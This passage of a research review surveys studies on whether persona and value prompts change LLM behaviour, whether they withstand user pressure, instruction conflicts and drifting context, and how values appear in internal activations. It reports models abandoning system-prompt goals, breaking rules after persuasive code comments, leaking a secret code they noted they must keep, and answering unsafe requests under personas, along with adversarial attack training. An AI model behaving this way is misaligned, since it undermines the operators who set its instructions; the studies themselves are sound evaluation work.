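The researchers then measured how well a model's scores revealed whether the persona was in the prompt. They used logistic regression, in which each coefficient shows how the odds change when a score rises by one standard deviation:

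change in odds = e^coefficient.

The coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, which multiplies the odds by about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03 (p = 0.67), which leaves the odds almost unchanged. It ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across three wordings of the persona, so one wording may have had a small effect. The self-control persona also clearly changed self-reports but had no significant effect on the card task.

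These models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen, are now old, and half have eight billion weights or fewer. The test was also hard to pass, because an agreeable person can disagree about a moral dilemma and be nice about it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, reports that even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.2.

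For the follow-up, the team wrote questions about the behaviour itself, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this game, and put them to 11 models, some of them newer. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy about as well as people's intentions predict their actions, with an average correlation of 0.40. Broad personality scores did not predict these behaviours.

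Moving the questions to a separate conversation lowered the correlation between self-reported and actual sycophancy from 0.47 to −0.07. The models had apparently been acting in line with answers that were still in their input. Adding one of 30 character descriptions made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but did not restore the correlation with behaviour in any model. These characters were not written to be more or less sycophantic, so the result counts against the idea that any stable character will make a model act as it says it will, but tells us less about prompts that target a particular value.

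### Decisions do move, but by less

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) chose their tests more carefully in *ActTraitBench*. They wrote short scenarios and kept only the 11 in which human volunteers' decisions tracked their personality scores. In each scenario, the respondent picks a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scored the number and explanation together from 1 to 5 on the relevant trait.

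The researchers told 14 models to play personas with a score of 4 or 2 on a trait. The table gives the average distance from these targets for six of the models.

| Model | Distance in self-reports | Distance in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.12 | 0.55 |

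Self-reports were closer to the target than decisions in 12 of the 14 models. But the decisions did respond to the personas. Suppose a model ignored its persona and always scored the same number, c, on its decisions. Its average distance from the two targets would be

(|4 − c| + |c − 2|) / 2,

which is at least 1 whatever c is. All 14 models scored below 1, and most were between 0.4 and 0.7. Some of this apparent transfer may come from the explanations, because a model can word an explanation to suit its persona whatever number it picked.

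Yang and colleagues also narrowed the gap between self-reports and decisions by having the model state its personality, identify which of its traits the situation involved, and plan a consistent action before deciding. This reduced the mean squared difference between the two sets of scores by 21% on average. In a comparison on seven models, leaving out the trait-identification step removed about two thirds of the benefit, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning didn't help. A simple reminder of the persona gave about four fifths of the full procedure's benefit. The models evidently had the information they needed but often failed to use it without a cue, although each method was run only once.

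### The same persona in three stories

An operator who writes a persona for an agent may later give that agent a different job. To test what happens then, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games for *The Story Shapes the Agent*, with nearly the same structure but different stories. In one, the player is a student investigating a disease outbreak on a tropical island. In another, the player is an engineer dealing with a computer fault, and in the third, a detective looking for a stolen diamond in a Victorian mansion.

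Each game has four stages and six locations. On each turn, the player can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another location. The player can use each source only once per stage. Between stages, the software clears everything in the conversation except the previous answer.

The ten personas were learning styles, each described in about 80 words that stayed the same in all three games. One liked to learn through conversation, for example, and another focused on the big picture. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B played seven scenarios per game, three times with each persona:

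3 models × 3 games × 10 personas × 7 scenarios × 3 attempts = 1,890 sessions.

The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. All three models read most in the computer game, talked most in the medical game and tested most in the mansion. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned these habits from text in which doctors consult, engineers look things up and detectives examine evidence. To check this, they predicted that a fourth game, set in a kitchen, would produce more talking than the average of the other three, and it did.

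The habits were often bad tactics. Reading more was associated with success in the computer game, but in two of the three models, talking more in the medical game and testing more in the mansion were associated with failure.

How much the story matters relative to the persona depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose. The ten personas all describe sensible ways of investigating, and may differ less from each other than a story about an epidemic differs from one about a burglary. Within a single story, success rates still ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona.

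The stronger evidence against transfer is that a persona's effects in one game poorly predicted its effects in another. A program trained to recognise the ten personas from an agent's behaviour in one game was right 10.4% of the time when tested on a different game, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Why the talkative persona travelled

Some personas did better than this average. To find them, the researchers described each persona's behaviour in each game with 16 measurements, such as the share of actions spent talking, and compared these with the average for that game. They then calculated

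consistency = average correlation between the persona's profiles in each pair of games.

A score of 1 would mean that the persona changed behaviour in the same way in every story. Averaged across models, the conversational persona scored highest, at 0.44, and the big-picture persona lowest, at −0.13. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, since every game offers an action that corresponds to "conversation" but none offers one that corresponds to seeing the big picture.

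They tested this by rewriting the conversational persona in abstract language, with phrases such as "dialogic sense-making" in place of "conversation" and "discussion". On GPT-4o, the persona's consistency fell by 95%, from 0.22 to 0.01. The same rewriting reduced consistency by 57%, from 0.86 to 0.37, for a persona that liked to examine every available resource.

The 95% figure overstates the precision of the result. Most of the original persona's consistency came from a high correlation between two of the games, and the plausible range for the drop runs from 0.04 to 0.38. The second persona had ranked only ninth for consistency in the main experiment, so the measure seems to vary a lot between models or runs. The abstract versions were also harder to understand, which could by itself have weakened their effect. Still, the abstract version of the conversational persona talked slightly more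 than average in all three games, so a disposition can apparently transfer weakly without a matching action word.

Naming the action worked better, though the story still influenced what the agents did. When the researchers told GPT-4o to devote at least 60% of its actions to reading, talking or testing, the named action became more common in eight of nine cases. But its share differed between games by 17 to 27 percentage points. In the mansion, where agents already ran a lot of tests, telling them to test had no effect.

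Value prompts vary in how closely they relate to the actions available in a task. The power prompt used by Yehudai and colleagues mentions control over resources, which is closely related to keeping 15 shekels. It also mentions prestige, which would give an agent very little guidance in choosing between reading a document and running a test.

### Values for web agents

Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, tested how naming a value in the instructions affects the way web agents do practical tasks. They copied six kinds of website, including an online shop, a flight-booking site and a restaurant guide, and gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk or renting a car. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator. The instructions mentioned one of six values, one of six concrete preferences (such as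 vegan products), or neither.

Three of the six values, universalism, tradition and conformity, are among Schwartz's ten. The others were frugality, convenience and innovation. The agents' notes refer to the values of a user called Sarah, so the agents were serving her values rather than playing a person who held them. That is probably more useful to most operators.

The values changed what the agents chose. Agents prompted with universalism looked for organic milk, and those prompted with tradition looked for family-owned cafés. The values also changed the actions the agents took to reach a choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the action sequences of two runs had an average similarity of 0.17 if the runs shared a value and 0.08 if they didn't. Agents with a concrete preference tended to go straight to a matching filter or search term, whereas those with a value first worked out what it might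 mean on that page.

Agents had to work out how a value applied to the task, and they sometimes interpreted it poorly. One agent planned to find a traditional café but then filtered for ratings above four stars and picked the first result. Agents also justified organic milk as innovative when they saw nothing more innovative.

Agents often followed discounts, bestseller badges and other promotions rather than the values in their instructions. When they shopped for headphones for a frugal user, they consistently took the first pair with a discount badge, even though comparable pairs without a badge cost less. GPT-4o agents given values took an average of 5.9 steps on tasks without promotions and 2.6 on tasks with them. Only six of the 14 tasks had promotions, and some tasks are shorter than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of task.

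Even with no stated value, the agents favoured cheap and highly rated products. The headphones they chose were cheaper than about 90% of those available. A frugality prompt can therefore change little, and an agent that buys cheap headphones under one might have bought them without it.

### Side effects on unrelated tasks

A persona can also change how well a model performs an unrelated task. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) tested three models on household, shopping, card-game and computing tasks, using 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion and profession. DeepSeek-V3 won 71.2% of its card games with no persona and 45.0% when told it was from Africa. Results on the computing tasks usually changed by only 2 to 5 percentage points, and some personas improved performance.

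Some of the drop could come from extra text, because the persona came in a short exchange in which the model agreed to help, and the unprompted model had no such exchange. Unless the card game gives very erratic results, the identity probably mattered too, since DeepSeek-V3 won 77.0% of its games as a white person with otherwise identical wording. The identities did not rank consistently. A Christian persona, for example, made DeepSeek-V3 much worse at cards and GPT-4o-mini slightly better.

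*Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that identity personas made multiple-choice answers less stable on unrelated tasks such as maths. Accuracy differed more between personas in a Llama model with one billion weights than in one with eight billion.

Even personas meant to help can make a model less accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested expert personas on six mostly small, older models. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short persona and to 66.3% with a long one. The personas improved performance on other tasks, such as extracting information from a text in the right format. Hu and colleagues think a persona puts a model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

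Side effects also appear in larger and newer models. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, such as a cardiologist writing a clinical guideline, and ran each with and without the role. They also added strict rules that a program could check, such as a ban on commas. The table shows how the role changed the results for five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

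| Model | Obeying strict rules | Expert depth | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +9.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

All eight models broke the rules more often when given a role, although the role gave them no reason to use commas. Ji and colleagues also warn that roles lead models to add unsupported details, such as citations. That effect was small, at most 2.5 points in every model.

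Personas also change how often models refuse requests, but this side effect is less consistent. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models playing characters were more willing to answer unsafe requests in every category except discrimination. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that either of two personas made models much less likely to refuse a psychology task about favouring one's own group. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 15 demographic personas on 16 models and concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas on unnecessary refusals. Some personas did increase these refusals, but the choice of model and task mattered a lot.

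Because of these side effects, an experiment on transfer needs a second persona prompt of similar length, with an unrelated or opposite value. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a power prompt makes an agent compete harder at cards or just play worse.

### Why some studies find strong transfer

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Song and colleagues, for example, found that demographic personas had clearer effects on answers to questionnaires than on responses to requests for advice. Even questions designed for language models can be a poor guide to behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about habits such as refusing too often or adding unwanted disclaimers. Without a persona, the models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their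 behaviour.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a modest match between answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire and choices in scenarios, in people as well as models. A fair test of a value prompt is therefore whether it shifts choices as much as a real difference in values would, rather than whether choices match questionnaire answers perfectly.

Actions aren't always harder to shift than words, though. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put agents in a simulated home and gave each a set of weights on seven values adapted from Schwartz's. A model then tried to infer each agent's priorities from its actions. The inferred and assigned rankings agreed well, at 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, even for agents with simple software. Human judges also did much better than chance. These agents' only task was to pursue their values,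 whereas a web agent had to finish a purchase and was shown a discount badge.

The shift also carries over more strongly when the prompt nearly names the behavior being tested. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sakai and colleagues in which an agreeable personality led GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. "Agreeable" is almost a synonym for "cooperative", but it is much less closely related to changing one's mind about a moral dilemma. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), personality traits assigned to Gemini 2.0 Flash also affected cooperation and movement in a social game, but not always as they do in people. Neurotic people tended to keep switching strategy, while neurotic agents moved away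 from the others.

Experiments on models' internal activations show a similar pattern. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), directions derived from descriptions of a trait changed what models said about their risk-taking but almost never changed how much risk they took. Directions derived from task instructions could change both, although this depended heavily on shortcut cues.

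Newer models do not always act more like their assigned personas than older ones. GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated when given an agreeable persona, while recent models in *ActTraitBench* still made decisions that did not match their personas. DeepSeek-V4 Pro described its assigned persona about four times as accurately as GPT-4o did, but its decisions were slightly further from the target. If this pattern holds more widely, questionnaires will become less reliable for checking whether a prompt has changed a model's decisions as models get better at describing their assigned personas.

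## Does the shift hold when someone pushes against it?

Recent models usually keep following a system prompt when a user simply tells them to do something else. They are less reliable when a user argues with them over several rounds, or when the conversation contains many examples of the opposite behaviour. Most of the evidence is about rules, goals and opinions, because researchers have rarely prompted a model to adopt a value and then tried to talk it out of that value.

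Suppose a system prompt tells a model to value power, and the model is about to keep the 15 shekels in the charity game. A user might argue that this is selfish, cite an ethics professor or describe how poor the partner is. Another user might give a contrary instruction, such as "put other people first from now on". Or nobody might object, but the conversation might already contain thirty rounds in which the assistant gave the money away.

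### Who is entitled to overrule the prompt?

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, credit Wallace and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2024 and give OpenAI's current order:

system > developer > user > tool.

In this scheme, system messages come from the company that provides the model, and developer messages come from whoever builds an application on it. Tool messages are text that the model gets from files and from software such as search engines.

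A lower-ranked instruction counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked one. Formally, the model starts with every possible response and goes down the ranks, narrowing the set each time:

allowed responses = responses allowed so far ∩ responses that fit the new instruction.

If no response can satisfy both a new instruction and the earlier one, the model ignores the new one. For example, a developer might tell a sales assistant to be honest. If a user asks for French, the assistant should give honest answers in French. If the user then tells it to hide a product's faults, it can't follow both instructions, so it stays honest. A user who only argues that honesty is overrated hasn't given an instruction, so the developer's prompt still applies.

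Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini to follow this order using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each task had a simple high-ranked rule, such as including the word "kiwi", and a program that checked whether the response followed it. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule and revised them after seeing which attempts failed, so the attacks got harder as GPT-5 Mini improved. Other tasks penalised GPT-5 Mini for refusing harmless requests, so that it couldn't score well by refusing everything.

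Training raised the average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score rose from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks. The model did slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

Other teams have tried different training methods. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) adds an instruction for the model to reason about how the system and user messages relate before it answers. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, focus on everyday conflicts, such as when the system prompt requires a data format but the user wants plain text. They use a logic program to work out which instructions should apply, then train a model to prefer responses that follow them.

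Values are harder to train this way than the rules in IH-Challenge, because a program can check a reply for the word "kiwi" but not whether it puts honesty first. The trained GPT-5 Mini also improved on conflicts that other models had to grade. This suggests the training might also help with value prompts, though those conflicts didn't test them.

### Contradictory instructions

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked instructions, five times each. In some, a user asked for something the system prompt ruled out. In others, the user set an ordinary task and a tool returned text containing a conflicting instruction. The table shows how often, on average, the models followed the higher-ranked instruction.

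| Higher-ranked requirement | Against a user | Against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | – |
| How to use a permitted tool | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Language, wording and format | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accurate and complete information | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Keeping information private | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which tools to use | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Finishing the user's task | – | 66.6% |
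| Average | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The first row is closest to a value prompt because it includes rules such as never disparaging a brand. But a model can obey such a rule by avoiding a few kinds of statement, whereas a value has to guide choices the prompt doesn't mention.

Results differed widely between models. GPT-5.4 scored 97.8% overall and Qwen3-235B only 32.9%. When the system prompt told models to ignore attempts to override a rule, and closed some loopholes, the average rate at which they obeyed the rule under direct challenge rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the average to 85.0%, but models then had to give that refusal as well as obey the rule. An operator who wants a value to hold should probably say in the prompt that users can't change it.

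All of these tests had a single user message. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) put zero, four or eight ordinary exchanges between the system instruction and the user's conflicting one. They tested three models that write out their reasoning before answering, and used a judge model to find where each failure began. A model could fail by overlooking an instruction, by noticing both but prioritizing the wrong one, or by making the right decision and then writing a reply that contradicts it.

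Failures generally became more common as the two instructions moved apart, particularly for rules about format and wording. Qwen3.6-35B mostly chose the wrong instruction when the two were adjacent, but increasingly overlooked the system instruction as the distance grew. On safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed by noting the correct instruction in its reasoning and then breaking it in its reply. In one such failure, a model noted that it mustn't reveal a secret code, then included the code in its reply. Written reasoning isn't a perfect record of what a model computes, so these diagnoses are approximate.

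In another test, the system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English, and the user asked it to rewrite its last reply in French. It kept to English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. Yet when the researchers asked it whether the request conflicted with its instructions, it almost always answered correctly. Like the agent that knew about Paul but answered as Claude, it had the information but often didn't act on it. Having a model check its draft and rewrite it if necessary reduced violations of system prompt rules like this one by 81% to 99% across three models, but increased the median response time by 48%.

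### Arguments and appeals

Models often change their stated opinions when someone argues with them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025), pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions on which they tended to disagree. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. The figures were 72.7% and 27.2% when one model tried to persuade the other with factual arguments, and 65.7% and 29.3% when it appealed to empathy.

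The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. Both models changed these choices in about 40% of cases. Stated positions mostly changed in the first few rounds, while the changes in tool choice kept growing as the conversation went on. Checking a model's stated position after one objection could therefore miss later changes in its tool choices.

These positions were the models' defaults rather than values set by a prompt. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) also tested defaults, and found that user pressure raised GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful answers about conflicts from 13% to 100%. Newer models did better overall, but even the best were vulnerable to pressure.

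Some of these changes might have happened without any pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) gives models an answer they have supposedly already chosen and measures how often they abandon it. At one stage of its training, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the answer with a probability of 0.46 even after a neutral message. A fair measure is therefore

yielding = rate of change under pressure − rate of change after a neutral message.

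Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes of opinion last. Three small models chose a side on each of 56 controversial claims, read an argument for the other side, answered eight unrelated questions and then gave their opinion again. The arguments used five tactics, including logic, expert authority and urgency, and the study also included a condition without persuasion. The table shows how often a model changed its opinion and kept the new one after the unrelated questions.

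| Model | No tactic | Least effective tactic | Most effective tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 51.5% | 63.3% | 69.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 32.7% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 65.8% | 80.6% |

The most effective tactic for persuading GPT-4.1 nano, an appeal to authority, added only 18 percentage points to how often it changed its opinion, which was already above 50%. Llama changed its opinion less often when someone tried to persuade it, but its opinions were so unstable that it barely had a consistent position.

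Jeong and colleagues also looked for "persuasion propagation", an effect of persuasion on later, unrelated tasks. After reading a persuasive argument, agents spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more sites than after a neutral exchange of the same form. In coding tasks, they finished faster and made larger revisions.

But this is weak evidence that a changed opinion affects later work. Agents with no earlier conversation behaved more like the persuaded group than the neutral one, so the neutral exchange may have caused much of the difference. Web activity also increased whether or not the argument had persuaded the agent, and models that were easier to persuade didn't reliably show larger changes.

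A more direct manipulation had a clearer effect. Agents made an average of 3.2 searches when told just before the task that they believed an unrelated claim, and 4.4 when told that they disbelieved it. An assigned belief can apparently affect unrelated work.

*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced PERSIST, a test that applies pressure after a persona has been established. The persona is a profile of the user's preferences that the assistant is supposed to remember, not a character for the model to play. Each conversation establishes the preferences, then introduces vague or passing remarks that might seem to contradict them, and ends with six kinds of social pressure: authority, conformity, emotion, urgency, offers of a favour in return, and appeals to the relationship.

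The researchers compared several ways of helping a small Llama model keep track of the user. Their own method sorts each new remark by whether it should change the stored profile, wait for clarification or have no effect. It scored 76.4 for resisting blind compliance, and the best existing method scored 66.1. These scores pool social pressure with ambiguous and contradictory remarks, so they don't show which of these is hardest to resist.

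The most relevant result for value prompts is that the new method wrongly accepted contradictory evidence 11.6% of the time when it had already established a preference, but 20.9% of the time when the pressure came first. A value that a prompt sets before any argument begins might resist pressure better in a similar way. However, giving way is sometimes correct in PERSIST because users are entitled to change their own preferences, whereas a user may have no right to change an operator's prompt.

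### A context full of contrary behaviour

The strongest evidence on contrary context comes from Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They had models manage a simulated investment fund, with a system prompt telling them to maximise profit. Profitable shares and low-emission shares were always different, so the models had to choose. Over 30 rounds, they received messages from stakeholders worried about the environment. The researchers measured

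drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total money.

A drift of 0 means all the money follows the goal, and 1 means all of it goes against the goal. If the goal is profit, and three quarters of the money is in profitable shares and the rest in low-emission ones, drift is 0.25.

GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models barely did. The researchers then gave the newer models a record of 30 rounds in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue for ten more. In another test, a user message at the start told the models to minimise emissions, contradicting the system prompt. In a third, each model pursued profit for 15 rounds before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal.

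| Model | User contradicts the goal | Model inherits a drifting record | System prompt changes the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Always kept the system's goal | Returned to the goal | Switched |
| GPT-5 mini | Always kept the system's goal | Returned to the goal | Switched |
| Qwen3-235B | Third best | Continued drifting | Didn't switch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Worse than Qwen3-235B | Recognised the goal but struggled to return | Switched |
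| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Mostly followed the user | Recognised the goal but struggled to return | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly followed the user | Continued drifting | Switched |

Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of the inheritance test. In a longer version, most of the other models invested new money correctly but failed to sell their inherited shares. GPT-5 mini returned fully to the goal only when the system prompt said that the goal applied to existing holdings as well as new money.

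How well a model followed the instruction hierarchy did not reliably predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B did better than Gemini when a user contradicted the system prompt, but worse in several of the drift tests. One likely reason is that the inherited record contains only examples, with no conflicting instruction for the hierarchy to overrule. Models tend to continue the pattern of recent text, which also seems to explain much of the drift that occurs when nobody pressures the model.

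Tests of the hierarchy give conflicting results. Qwen3-235B came third in the investment test but had the lowest score of all 32 configurations in IH-Benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mostly followed the user in the investment test, yet it obeyed the system prompt 91.3% of the time in IH-Benchmark. The model versions or settings may differ, but the tests also used different kinds of instructions. IH-Benchmark mostly used explicit rules, while the investment prompt set a goal, which a model could reasonably treat as something a user may change. A value prompt is more like a goal than a rule, so high scores on rules may overstate how well it would hold.

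The inheritance results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room where agents ranked patients, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after inheriting a bad record. Menon and colleagues suggest this task was simpler and less ambiguous.

### Are values that agree with training harder to dislodge?

The shift probably holds, but the evidence comes mainly from three models and a few safety-related values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), agents completed 12 programming tasks in a row under a system prompt that favoured one value over another. In one setting, the prompt required them to put passwords directly in the code for convenience, and in the opposite setting it prohibited this for security. Comments in the code gave reasons to break whichever rule applied.

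GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly broke a system prompt rule favouring convenience when code comments appealed to security, but they rarely broke one favouring security. Both also abandoned a rule to export personal data unaltered when comments appealed to privacy, but kept to the opposite rule. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking a rule to favour speed over security in every run, while Haiku rarely broke it. Code comments rank below the system prompt in the instruction hierarchy, so they shouldn't have overridden it.

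Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception. It sometimes abandoned privacy when comments said that anonymous data was less useful, so a model can abandon even a value associated with safety.

The asymmetry could reflect a difference in the strength of the arguments on the two sides as well as the models' trained values. A regulator demanding better protection for personal data is more believable than one demanding less, and a sensible programmer might also stop putting passwords in code after a security reviewer's warning.

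The emergency-room experiment is some evidence against a general asymmetry. The system prompt told models to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. The prompt presumably conflicted with the models' training, yet most of the newer ones kept following it. The researchers didn't test a prompt to treat the sickest first against pressure to favor insured patients, so we can't tell whether models would have followed that prompt even more consistently.

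*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on Schwartz's ten values. In both models tested, a prompt naming any one of the values as the supreme principle moved it to first place. This included power, which had ranked ninth in one model and tenth in the other. But when other prompts invited ten models to praise power, their answers were still slightly negative, averaging −0.06 on a scale from −2 to 2. When invited to criticise universalism, the models still defended it, with an average of 0.79. A model can therefore put power first when told to while remaining reluctant to endorse it, which might make the value easier to argue away, though the researchers didn't test this.

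To test the asymmetry properly, researchers would need to prompt the same model with opposing values, such as power and benevolence, and challenge each with equally strong arguments. They would also need a neutral conversation for comparison, and copies of the model with no value prompt. A model that shifts away from power may be returning to its default, whereas one that shifts away from benevolence has to depart from both its prompt and its training. If benevolence holds better, only the unprompted copies can show how much of that is due to the prompt.

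## Does the shift reach the model's internal representations?

A value prompt changes a model's internal representations. Part of the change matches what happens when the model expresses the value unprompted. Another part is similar whichever value the prompt names, and seems to have more to do with following instructions. Studying this requires access to a model's internals, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

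### What would a deep shift look like?

Any change of prompt changes a model's activations, even when the prompt has nothing to do with values. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images preceded by different questions, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?". The activations differed slightly in the early layers, and the difference grew almost steadily from layer to layer.

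For a value shift to be deep, the prompt must change the model's choices by moving its activations along a value vector. The model should also use that same vector when it expresses the value without being told to. This last condition is the hardest to meet, because a model might express security through one mechanism when a user asks about door locks and through another when it follows a system prompt instruction to value security.

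### How to find a value vector and steer with it

For each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result:

stream after a layer = stream before the layer + the layer's result.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the list has 3,584 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,584-dimensional space. A concept may correspond to a direction in that space.

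The simplest way to look for such a direction is a difference in means. Researchers collect many responses that express a value and many that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

value vector = average activation (value expressed) − average activation (value not expressed).

Suppose the stream had only two numbers. If responses expressing power averaged (3, 1) and the others averaged (1, 1), the value vector would be (2, 0).

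So far this is only a correlation. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers use activation steering, which adds the vector to the activations while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + α × value vector.

The number α sets the strength. With α = 2, an activation of (1, 1) becomes (5, 1), and the later layers compute from the changed numbers. If the model then starts recommending rank and control, the direction can cause value-laden behaviour.

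Researchers compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity close to 0, so even a moderate similarity is unlikely to arise by chance.

### Values with and without a prompt

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) used these methods to compare prompted and unprompted values. They generated answers to 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, both with an empty system prompt and with a value prompt for each of Schwartz's ten values. The value prompts came in 500 versions so that the results wouldn't depend on one wording. GPT-4o-mini then judged which answers expressed the value. On a sample of 300, it agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time.

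This gave two vectors for each value. Both separate answers that express the value from answers that don't. The intrinsic vector does this for answers written when no prompt asks for the value, and the prompted vector does it for answers written under the value prompt.

The two vectors for the same value pointed partly in the same direction. To see what each could do alone, the researchers removed the overlap. If p is the prompted vector and i the intrinsic one,

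p without the overlap = p − (p·i / i·i) × i,

where p·i means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For example, if i is (2, 0) and p is (2, 2), then p·i and i·i are both 4, and the remainder is (2, 2) − (2, 0) = (0, 2). This is orthogonal to the intrinsic vector, meaning at right angles to it. The same procedure in the other direction reduces the intrinsic vector to (1, −1).

Han and colleagues then steered models with each vector and gave them the PVQ in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. They had derived the vectors from English answers only. The table shows the average change in the score for the targeted value. Most columns use the standard six-point ratings, but in the free-form version the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10.

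| Vector added | Qwen2.5-7B, ratings | Qwen2.5-7B, free-form | Llama 3.1 8B, ratings | Qwen2.5-1.5B, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 | +1.10 | −0.25 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 | +1.40 | −0.18 |
| Intrinsic without overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 | +0.37 | −0.43 |
| Prompted without overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 | +1.05 | −0.22 |

*The steering strength α was 4 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2 for the other models.*

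Removing the overlap between the two vectors cut the intrinsic vector's effect on Qwen2.5-7B's ratings by almost three quarters, but the prompted vector's effect by only about a quarter. The prompted vector therefore seems to contain most of what makes the intrinsic vector work, plus something else that raises the scores by itself. The pattern is the same in Llama.

The pattern disappears in the free-form answers, where both vectors lost about half their effect, so whatever the prompted vector adds shows up mainly in the ratings. The ratings are also raw rather than centred, so a vector that made the model agree with every portrait would raise them too.

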